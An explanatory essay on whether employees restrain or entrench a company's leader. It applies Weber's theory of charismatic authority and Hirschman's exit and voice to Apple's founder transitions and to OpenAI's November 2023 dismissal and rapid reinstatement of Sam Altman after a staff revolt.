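# Employee loyalty to founders and whether staff check or entrench a company's leader

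## Charismatic founders, boards and the power of employees

In most companies, the board of directors has the legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, even one who founded the company. But after dismissing a founder, the board still needs employees to work under a successor, and they may refuse. If enough of them do, the board keeps its legal powers but can do very little with them. In November 2023, most of the staff of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just dismissed.

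People who worry about company leaders having too much power often count employees as a safeguard, because employees can refuse orders, resign, or take what they know to someone outside. Employees can also use these powers to shield a leader from the board. The result may be entrenchment, where those with the formal right to remove or restrain a leader can no longer do so in practice. Corporate lawyers associate entrenchment mainly with share classes and takeover defences, but a workforce can also cause it without a change to the bylaws.

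### Three grounds for obedience

The usual vocabulary for this conflict comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English edition of the first part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. By that definition, a board's authority depends partly on whether the staff are likely to obey it. The bylaws entitle the directors to name a new chief executive, but that person has authority only to the extent that the staff are likely to do what he or she asks.

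Weber held that habit, affection, ideals and self-interest are not enough, even together, to make obedience reliable. People who obey normally also believe that the person giving orders has a right to give them, and Weber sorted authority into three pure types by what that belief rests on. Under legal authority (often called legal-rational), people obey a body of impersonal rules. Subordinates owe obedience to the rules rather than to the person holding office, and only within the limits the rules set for that office. Under traditional authority, people obey someone whose position long custom has made sacred or at least unquestioned. The third-generation head of a family firm comes close to this type. Under charismatic authority, people obey because they believe in a leader's exceptional personal qualities, with no support from rules or custom.

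Weber defined charisma by how followers regard a leader, whatever an outsider might think of the leader's gifts. His examples ranged from shamans and war heroes to Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. *Charisma disenchanted*, a study of Weber and his critics, argues that readers who take charisma in its everyday sense of personal magnetism misread him and come away with too strong an impression that such leaders are natural and unstoppable. A modern case study supports reading charisma as a relationship between a leader and other people. Wieser, Luedicke and Hemetsberger (2021) followed the chief executive of an Austrian shoe manufacturer and found that his authority took shape in public, as he staged it, admirers confirmed it and critics challenged it.

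If followers confer charisma, they can also withdraw it. Leaders have to keep proving themselves, and they are likely to lose their followers if they fail for long, especially if their leadership stops benefiting those followers. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance for droughts and floods and might have to abdicate. Founders prove themselves through product launches, funding rounds and a rising share price. But in Weber's account, charismatic leaders treat recognition as a duty and regard those who withhold it as delinquent. A group member who doubts the leader is therefore in a worse position than someone who merely disagrees with the boss about a budget.

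Charismatic authority also fits poorly with rules. In Weber's pure type, there are no appointments, careers or fixed areas of responsibility. The leader calls people to the work and steps in wherever he finds them wanting. Many young companies look a little like this, but the resemblance is loose, because Weber's pure disciples despise a regular income, while start-up employees have contracts, salaries and stock options. Weber did accept that a charismatic warrior's followers might seek booty, which stock options somewhat resemble. He warned that the pure types rarely occur in history, and a founder-led company usually combines legal authority, in its contracts and bylaws, with charismatic authority, in the way people decide what matters.

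Formal and personal authority usually coexist without trouble because the founder holds both. When the board dismisses the founder, the founder keeps only the personal kind. The directors appeal to the rules that give them the vote, but those rules give staff who followed the founder personally no reason to trust an interim replacement. There is no agreed procedure for settling the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the formal procedure should be obeyed. In practice, the outcome depends on which side can do without the other for longer.

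### How charisma turns into offices, shares and stories

Weber did not expect charisma to last. *The concept that went viral* quotes his forecast that every charisma moves toward "slow death by suffocation under the weight of material interests". Followers acquire families, salaries and positions that they want to keep, and the leader ages. As the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* entry explains, authority founded on a personal bond cannot directly survive the loss of the person, so a group that means to continue needs an orderly way to decide who is in charge. Routinization turns authority that rested on one person into offices, rules, property or tradition. It can lead to custom, to rational administration or, as the reference article *Charisma, Routinization of* quotes Weber, to a combination of both.

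According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, a charismatic leader's administrators tend to expand their own authority and regularize procedures, which limits the leader's freedom of action, and they occasionally depose the leader. Leaders can accept the smaller role, ignore the conflict, or fight back by keeping the movement in constant crisis, which prevents a stable structure from forming and keeps the leader seeming indispensable. This evidence comes mostly from studies of religious movements, and we shouldn't assume it applies to software companies. Still, it gives a reason to expect employees to restrain a founder regardless of their courage, because people who run departments want predictable rules, which also bind the founder.

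Technology companies have routinized their founders' charisma in several ways, which affect the board differently. The most direct is to give founders shares with extra votes. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and have given him a majority of the votes since the company went public in 2012, so the other shareholders cannot replace the directors against his wishes. This arrangement fits none of Weber's types well, because pure charisma recognizes no claim to power through property, and in pure legal authority the holder of an office does not own it. Extra-vote shares turn investors' admiration for a founder into a property right that remains after the admiration fades. A founder with these shares can legally keep control even if the whole workforce is disaffected. Employees' loyalty begins to affect who rules when a founder lacks such shares and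 depends on other people's support.

Company lore has a subtler influence. Employees who never met the founder can draw on the story of the garage where the company began, the founder's early letters to shareholders and the numbered list of principles to argue about what the founder would have wanted, which is an early form of traditional authority. Weber listed six ways in which a group may settle the succession to a charismatic leader, including designation by the leader and designation by the leader's own staff with the wider community's assent. A board that chooses from a recruiter's shortlist is using a different kind of process, and the person it chooses starts with less legitimacy.

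### Apple from 1985 to 2011

Apple's board was able to push aside a founder, whose authority passed to the office of chief executive. Steve Jobs co-founded the company in 1976 and in 1983 recruited John Sculley from PepsiCo as chief executive. By early 1985 the Macintosh computer, Jobs's own project, was selling far below forecast, and the two men had fallen out over whose fault it was. The directors backed Sculley, who took the Macintosh division away from Jobs. Jobs resigned in September and started another computer company, NeXT, with five Apple colleagues. Apple sued him. Few other employees followed him, and Sculley ran Apple for another eight years.

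In Weber's terms, the proof of Jobs's charisma had failed just before the contest. Jobs was also not the chief executive, so the directors already had one to support and did not need to find one overnight. Apple's employees in 1985 may still have felt loyal to him, but they did not express that loyalty as a threat.

By the end of 1996 Apple was losing money heavily and had agreed to buy NeXT, and in September 1997 Jobs became interim chief executive. He owned almost no Apple stock and had no special class of shares to give him control, but according to Walter Isaacson's 2011 biography he insisted that most of the directors resign. They did, which let him help choose the people who would oversee him. His power came from the directors' belief that he might save the company and that nobody else would. A board that believes this about a leader has little ability to restrain him.

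The later handover, from Jobs to Tim Cook, was gradual. Cook joined in 1998, ran operations, and stood in for Jobs during his medical leaves, so staff had practice taking orders from him while Jobs could still return. In 2008 Apple set up an internal school, Apple University, to teach managers how the company had reached its important decisions. When Jobs resigned in August 2011, he recommended in his letter that the board carry out its succession plan and name Cook, and it did. Cook later said Jobs had told him never to ask what Jobs would do. The company kept its staff and grew for more than a decade under a leader few people would call charismatic. Cook's experience running the company, the teaching of its past decisions and Jobs's endorsement all played a part, but their effects cannot be separated in a single case. Cook might have had a harder time without that endorsement, and most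 founders who leave their companies in a quarrel do not endorse a successor.

### What comparative research adds

Few studies compare organizations with charismatic founders. In the best known, from 1986, Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer compared two American organizations: Alcoholics Anonymous, co-founded by Bill Wilson, and the National Council on Alcoholism, founded by Marty Mann. They judged both founders charismatic and found that the charisma had been routinized much further in Alcoholics Anonymous. The elements of routinization they looked for were an administration separate from the founder, rites that pass the charisma on to others, written and oral traditions that carry the founder's message, members who continue to identify with the original mission, and a successor who resembles the founder.

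Awbrey (2008), in *Becoming Bureaucratic*, traced Alcoholics Anonymous over a longer period and divided its history into three stages. The first, up to 1949, was charismatic. The second, from 1950 to 1971, was patriarchal, with Wilson as a father figure and the written Twelve Traditions taking hold. Wilson died in January 1971, and the third stage, a rational one run through a conference and a central office, began in 1972. Awbrey concluded that the fellowship had become bureaucratic like other organizations, although other researchers had praised it for having almost no structure. Both studies concern voluntary bodies whose members hold no shares, so they apply to companies only by analogy. Beyer later used the theory to study SEMATECH, a semiconductor research consortium, and a doctoral dissertation, *How is charisma routinized?*, used that work as data for a computer simulation. The dissertation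 cites two leading leadership theorists who admitted in 1998 that they knew "almost nothing" about how charismatic leadership is routinized.

There is better evidence on the related question of whether charismatic chief executives are worth the loyalty they attract. Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues (2006), in *Does CEO charisma matter?*, collected 770 questionnaires from the top managers of 128 major American corporations and compared the managers' ratings of their chief executive's charisma with stock-market and accounting results before and after. Good results predicted higher charisma ratings later, but high ratings did not predict good results later. This held even when the analysis accounted for how uncertain each company's environment was, although theorists had most expected charisma to help in uncertain conditions. The University of Florida's *UF Study* (2002), which reports a survey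 of vice-presidents at 59 Fortune 500 companies, found that charismatic chief executives did not necessarily deliver better performance, though they tended to get better pay and perks. Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009) called the research as a whole "equivocal", and that seems fair. These samples consist of senior managers rating the chief executives of large, established corporations, so a founder could have a real effect on a company of fifty people that they would not show.

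The order of events that Agle and colleagues found is nonetheless what Weber's idea of proof would predict. Staff devotion after several good years is weak evidence that the leader caused them, but a board that tries to remove a leader while the company is doing well still faces that devotion at its strongest, whereas Apple's directors acted after a failure.

Leaders who are seen as charismatic in one job are not always seen that way in the next. Conger (1999), in *Charismatic and Transformational Leadership*, describes a field study of a school superintendent whose district saw her as charismatic during a crisis. When she later became state commissioner of education, few people saw her that way. The state's schools were not in crisis, she had to clear her actions with the governor's office, and the agency was too big for the personal bonds she had formed in the district. Employees who are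 sure they would follow their leader anywhere may be crediting the leader with an appeal that comes partly from the situation.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Weber explains why people obey, and *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a short book by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines what they do when they are unhappy. Members of an organization that is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Economists had mostly relied on exit, expecting firms to improve when they lost customers. But Hirschman had noticed that the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though shippers could switch to trucks. The shippers who cared most about service had switched, and they were the ones who would have complained the most had they stayed. When exit is easy, an organization can lose the people whose voice might have improved it.

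Loyal members put off leaving even when leaving would suit them, and while they stay they have a motive to speak. Hirschman argued that loyalty can strengthen voice in this way, especially when the loyal member could still leave, since management has more reason to listen to someone who may go than to someone who cannot. He also saw the danger that officials who disapproved of a policy could persuade themselves that things would get even worse if they resigned, and so stay to the end. He placed the boycott, in which people leave but promise to return if the organization changes, between exit and voice. A letter in which employees promise to resign unless the board meets a demand also falls between the two.

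Hirschman wrote about loyalty to an organization. Staff who are loyal to a leader also delay their exit and speak up, but they do so to prevent the loss of the leader rather than the decline of the organization, and the board takes the place of the management that has to listen to them. A large empirical literature now examines whether loyal employees in fact speak up more or mostly keep quiet.

### Refusing, leaving and telling

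Employees can restrain a leader by refusing to carry out an instruction. This works when the leader needs their particular skills and cannot quickly replace them, but it works badly for one person acting alone. Employees can also protect a leader by refusing to work for the replacement or to carry out the board's orders. Delay may help a dismissed founder as much as a picket line would, for example if the finance department takes three weeks to change the signatories on a bank account.

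Employees can resign on principle, which withdraws their labour from a leader and may alert others, but also removes a critic from the company. When many leave together, or credibly threaten to, they can destroy the value that the board is meant to govern. This collective exit threat is stronger the more a company's worth depends on what its people know. If all the researchers at a research laboratory left for a competitor, its board would have little left beyond computers and a lease, whereas a mining company that lost its staff would still have the mine.

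Employees can also check a leader by telling others about problems. Employee voice means choosing to speak up at work with concerns or suggestions meant to change something. When nobody inside will act, employees may take their concerns to directors, regulators or journalists. Directors rarely see a company's daily workings, and they learn about the chief executive largely from the chief executive and that person's subordinates. Employees can instead protect a leader by campaigning for them in public or through employee silence, which means deliberately withholding concerns or information that someone able to act on them would want. Silence is probably the most effective protection, because a board won't vote on a problem it never hears about.

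Senior staff close to the leader have an outsized part in this. In *Squires*, J. Mark Weber and Celia Moore use the word "squires" for key followers who make a charismatic leader acceptable to everyone else. Squires lend the leader legitimacy, model how to follow, buffer the leader from others, and translate the leader's wishes into terms that ordinary staff can use. The paper is theoretical and doesn't report measurements. If the theory is right, the people best placed to warn a board about a leader are also those whose daily work is to make things easier for that leader.

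Employees find it harder to restrain a sitting chief executive than to campaign for the return of a dismissed one. To restrain a chief executive, they must organize against someone who controls their pay and promotion, usually without knowing how many colleagues agree with them. When they want a dismissed one back, their managers may want the same and may have already drafted a letter calling for it. Collective action for leaders is therefore likely to be quicker and larger than collective action against them, even in a company where support and opposition are equally common.

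### What the staff are loyal to

Employees support a leader for different reasons, which look much the same to a board but strongly affect what happens next. Personal loyalty is attachment to a particular leader that persists when the leader's interests and the organization's diverge. Organizational identification is the degree to which members define themselves by their organization and feel its successes and failures as their own. Belief in a mission is commitment to a purpose, which another organization might serve better. Financial interest is concern for the value of salary and shares. Each can be tested by changing one factor, holding the others steady, and seeing whether the support survives.

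| Attachment | The change | What staff do if this is what moves them |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loyalty | The leader goes to a company with a different purpose and no better pay | They follow |
| Organizational identification | The leader goes, and the company carries on | They stay |
| Belief in a mission | The leader stays and abandons the purpose | They object or resign |
| Financial interest | A successor is certain to secure the same pay and share price | They stop asking for the old leader |

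Employees' attachments are hard to separate because a crisis seldom changes one thing at a time and successful leaders bind the attachments together. Fanelli and Misangyi (2006) quote earlier research that links a charismatic leader's emphasis on collective identity at once to identification with the leader, trust in the leader, identification with the unit and willingness to sacrifice for the unit. Conger says the personal attachment grows as subordinates come to judge their own worth by the leader's approval, and the fear of falling out of the inner circle keeps them striving for it. He adds that people who join a founder's start-up may come as much for the challenge and the chance of wealth as for the founder, and that theories that portray followers as needy and dependent drew largely on cults and political movements. He thought the evidence on business was thin, consisting of selected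 cases and speculation.

Explanations of employee loyalty deserve particular scrutiny, whether they cite money or omit it. An employee whose shares will be worth a great deal if the founder stays has a reason to support the founder even without feeling any affection for them, and may sincerely describe that reason as belief in the mission. Weber thought that material interest alone creates an unstable bond between a chief and his staff. This suggests a use for the test in the table's last row. If a board can credibly protect the value of employees' shares, it will soon learn how much of their loyalty to the founder had other sources.

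Some employees may also only pretend to support a leader. Weber remarked that individuals and whole groups can simulate loyalty out of opportunism, or submit because they see no acceptable alternative. Preference falsification is the modern term for publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold because of social pressure or fear of the consequences. An employee whose manager, colleagues and closest friends have all signed a petition has reasons to sign that have little to do with the leader it supports. Directors cannot tell which signatures are insincere, and since any signatory may leave if the others do, they may have to treat all of them as sincere.

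## OpenAI, November 2023: how a dismissal was reversed in five days

OpenAI's directors were unusually free to dismiss their chief executive. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a business under the nonprofit to raise capital. Employees and investors could hold stakes in it, and Microsoft became its biggest backer, but the nonprofit's board controlled the business and investors had no vote on who the directors were. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) pointed out that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

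The directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors' returns. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit has no owners, and that one of its board's most important responsibilities is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer to testify against OpenAI, but this part of his evidence is uncontroversial.

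The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. After three directors left during 2023, six remained. Two were Sam Altman, the co-founder who ran the company, and Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Those four were a majority, and Altman had no special shares that would let him outvote them.

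### The evidence came from senior staff

The case against Altman began with two of his own executives. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until departures from the board left a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for screenshots to support them.

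Sutskever gave them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to stop the discussions.

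At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition was slightly different. In it, he said he had considered removing Altman for a year and had collected the screenshots at the directors' request. At the trial, he also said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

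Sutskever testified that this material ran to 52 pages, while Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated the dismissal for the New Yorker in April 2026, described a dossier of about 70. Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. The larger figure probably counts both memos, although this is an inference, and the dossier may include pages from other colleagues.

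Farrow and Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no single damning episode, only many small incidents that together persuaded people like Sutskever. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the documents as proof that they could not trust Altman with a role on which humanity's future depended.

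Sutskever had checked very little of the memo. It claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, citing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He named several colleagues the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed this up. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Secrecy kept Altman from interfering, but it also kept the directors from corroborating the claims and left almost everyone else at the company unaware that there was a case against him.

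Murati, whom the board was about to appoint in Altman's place, also disagreed with his dismissal. In recorded testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her and others. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

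### From Friday to Wednesday

Around noon San Francisco time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. Soon afterwards they told Brockman that he would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. In a public statement, they said a review had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, but they gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and expressed "utmost confidence" in her.

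Microsoft had received little notice. Brockman resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team assessing risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had been there for seven years. At a company-wide meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

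By Saturday investors were working to bring Altman back. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but then let a deadline pass. McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

Over the weekend, the directors also tried to keep the company running by discussing a merger with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Under the merger, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief, and he recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

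Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to rehire him. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. It also promised to hire any OpenAI employee who chose to join them.

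The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November. The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* quotes its main passages. Employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said the signatories would soon leave for Microsoft unless the board met their demands. They wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated, and they wanted every current director to resign after the board had appointed two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. Sutskever signed the letter even though he was one of those directors, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

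An early count found 505 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to people with direct knowledge interviewed by the Financial Times (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, carried by The Irish Times). Other accounts give 745, but the source for 747 is clearer. Names were still being added on Monday, so the two figures may come from different hours. Either is about 97 percent of the staff.

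The directors still did not give in, and a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Taylor became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Shear, who had been in the job for about two days, said he was "deeply pleased", according to Fortune (2023).

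Employees had won most of what they asked for, though they failed to remove D'Angelo and got only one of the two directors they had suggested. In a message to them on 29 November, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. Pachocki, Sidor and Madry had come back.

### Staff, investors and Microsoft

Staff, investors and Microsoft all pushed the board towards the same result, so it is hard to say whose pressure decided the matter. But each group had a different kind of leverage, and the order of events helps somewhat in separating their effects.

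Investors had the weakest legal position. They could not vote out the directors, and the directors did not owe them a return. They could withhold money, including from a planned sale of employees' shares, and they could sue. Someone at a venture fund told the Financial Times on Monday that legal action might come the next day. But investors had already been campaigning for Altman when the directors rejected him and hired Shear on Sunday, so their displeasure alone was not enough to reverse the dismissal.

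Microsoft had no vote either. It had pledged up to $13 billion and provided OpenAI with hardware, so its support mattered. Yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would support Altman at either company and that Microsoft would benefit in both cases. Microsoft therefore had less need than the other investors to insist on Altman's reinstatement. Its main contribution was the job offer, which gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go together.

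That offer made the staff's threat to leave together much more believable. OpenAI's researchers would have found work without it, because the head of Salesforce was offering to match their salaries and rival AI companies were recruiting them. But they would have scattered, and a board might have hoped to keep those who valued their teams and current projects. At Microsoft they could expect to keep working with the same colleagues under the same leader. The offer's effect also depended on how many staff would accept it. If only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers had accepted, OpenAI would have lost some important people but stayed in business.

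The testimony also suggests that the staff helped bring about the reversal. Sutskever told the court that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He said he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and had not at first known about contingency plans such as Microsoft's, so by his account that offer played little part in his initial alarm. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". In the deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Any new chief executive would have needed those executives to run the company.

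The directors had also expected pressure from employees least. Sutskever had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. The law firm that later reviewed the events found that the board had not anticipated that the dismissal would destabilize the company. If the directors had foreseen the reaction, they might have lined up a willing successor and spoken to Microsoft first.

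I think the staff's threat was decisive and that Microsoft's offer made it so. But the directors had seen nearly all the signatures by Monday night and still refused to resign. They may have needed another day to absorb what the letter meant, or the continued talks with investors and Microsoft may also have influenced them. Nobody learned how many of the 747 signatories would have left. Sutskever's change of side probably mattered less than many accounts suggest, because the other three directors were still a majority of the four-person board and never lost the legal power to keep Altman out.

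The directors' response to the threat depended on how they understood their duty. By Sutskever's account, when the executives said that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that these were not extreme enough. A threat to ruin a company is less likely to sway directors who think its mission might survive the ruin.

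### The review and the trial

Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but no full report. The New Yorker reported that the lack of a written report surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed his account.

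According to the summary, the old board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

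That last finding means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss Altman; he could still have misled them. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Without a published report, outsiders cannot check which incidents the lawyers examined or how serious they thought them.

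The former directors described their reasons in more detail in Musk v. Altman. Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a competing AI company, accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was no single cause, but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Altman rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

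Safety does come into these accounts, despite WilmerHale's finding. Toner said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and Sutskever's memo discussed a dispute over whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through one. These accounts can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding if the directors objected to what Altman told people about safety and had not judged any particular product dangerous.

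The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats, and Sutskever and Murati had both founded AI companies. Sutskever also had a reason to protect OpenAI, since he still owned a stake he valued at about $7 billion. More seriously, the witnesses were not fully independent of one another. Sutskever's memo included Murati's screenshots and went to Toner and McCauley. Farrow and Marantz provide some outside support, because they spoke to more than a hundred people and heard similar complaints from many of them.

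On 18 May 2026 the jury found that the statute of limitations barred Musk's claims because he had sued too late. It did not rule on whether Altman had been candid with the board.

### Whether Altman ended up less constrained

For a few months, Altman had less formal power than before the dismissal. He had no board seat, and lawyers were investigating him. On 8 March 2024 he rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

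These changes could improve oversight. The new directors knew large organizations well, and Sutskever had blamed the rushed dismissal on the old board's inexperience. A hotline lets employees reach the board without relying on a chief scientist to collect screenshots in secret. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

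OpenAI's structure also changed in 2025. In May it dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit received 26 percent of it and Microsoft about 27 percent. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so a board can still legally dismiss Altman, though investors now hold conventional shares in a company with much more money at stake.

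In practice, Altman probably faces less constraint than he did before November 2023. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats within a week. Sutskever and Murati, the two executives who had supplied the evidence, left the company in May and September 2024. Sutskever said he left to pursue a new vision, and it would be wrong to assume that Altman forced either of them out. Even so, directors and executives with similar concerns now know that the last attempt to remove him failed.

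This does not prove that Altman is entrenched, because no board has tried to remove him since. Directors with a prepared successor, published evidence and Microsoft's agreement might succeed where the old board failed. But they would have to win over the employees before announcing the decision, which is difficult to do without alerting the chief executive.

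## Why staff rally to a leader dismissed without explanation

On 20 November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter supporting Altman. Such near-unanimity is hard to explain, because employees of a company that size disagree about most things, usually including the chief executive. Even Sutskever and Murati signed, though they had supplied the case against Altman only weeks before. Either almost everyone had their own reason to sign, or the growing list of names persuaded people who would not otherwise have signed.

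The signatories wanted Altman back and the directors gone, but they worded their threat to leave for Microsoft loosely. In the passage reprinted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), they wrote that they "may choose to resign", and then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board gave way. An employee could want both changes without intending to leave.

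### Loyalty to Altman and anger at the directors

Many employees backed Altman before there was a letter to sign or a job at Microsoft to go to. According to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, most of the staff, including Murati, publicly declared their support on the Saturday night. Such messages required no sacrifice, so they are evidence of little more than goodwill. The three researchers who resigned on Friday are better evidence of loyalty, because they gave up their jobs before knowing whether anyone would join them, though they may also have acted out of anger at the directors. Altman had also helped choose his supporters. Earlier that year he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still approved every hire.

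Employees' later statements are evidence against unconditional loyalty in the rest of the company. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former staff told Business Insider they had not wanted to join Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic. Wccftech, a technology news site, relays that a former employee called the move a bluff. People attached mainly to Altman should have been content at Microsoft, where he would have run the new group. These employees apparently wanted Altman at OpenAI and wanted to keep their existing jobs and shares.

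Employees also had good reason to be angry at the directors, whether or not they liked Altman. The directors had not explained the dismissal even inside the company, according to SemiAnalysis. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security. That ruled out the reasons that might have seemed serious enough and left one that sounded trivial. The signatories complained that they had received no clear explanation, as The Decoder (2023) reported. They also objected that the directors had replaced Murati within two days of dismissing Altman, in a passage quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

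Anger at the silence cannot be the whole explanation. Employees who only wanted to know what had happened could have waited for the investigation that Shear announced as part of his 30-day plan. They kept signing, perhaps because they distrusted an inquiry run by the directors' appointee. Sutskever is a clearer counterexample, since he knew the directors' reasons better than anyone else who signed.

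### The share sale and the fear of collapse

OpenAI was a private company, so employees had to wait for a sale arranged by the company to sell their shares. When Altman was dismissed, one was only weeks away. Thrive Capital, a venture fund, had offered to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, in a deal due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale went ahead after his return. The New York Times reported its completion in February 2024, at a valuation of $80 billion or more.

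The planned sale explains why employees wanted Altman back better than it explains why they threatened to leave. As Fortune pointed out, they also had a lot to lose if everyone moved to Microsoft. Someone who cared only about the money would have signed the letter and hoped never to have to leave. The sale also doesn't explain well why recent recruits signed, since they had little or nothing to sell. Many of them must have signed, because OpenAI had grown quickly that year and only 23 people did not sign.

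*Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he changed course because he feared for the company, after most of the staff had threatened to quit. The Observer reported that he called the reversal a "Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate last throw. He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares. If his account is accurate, he could sign the staff letter without having changed his mind about Altman's honesty, because he thought keeping Altman out would do more harm than taking him back.

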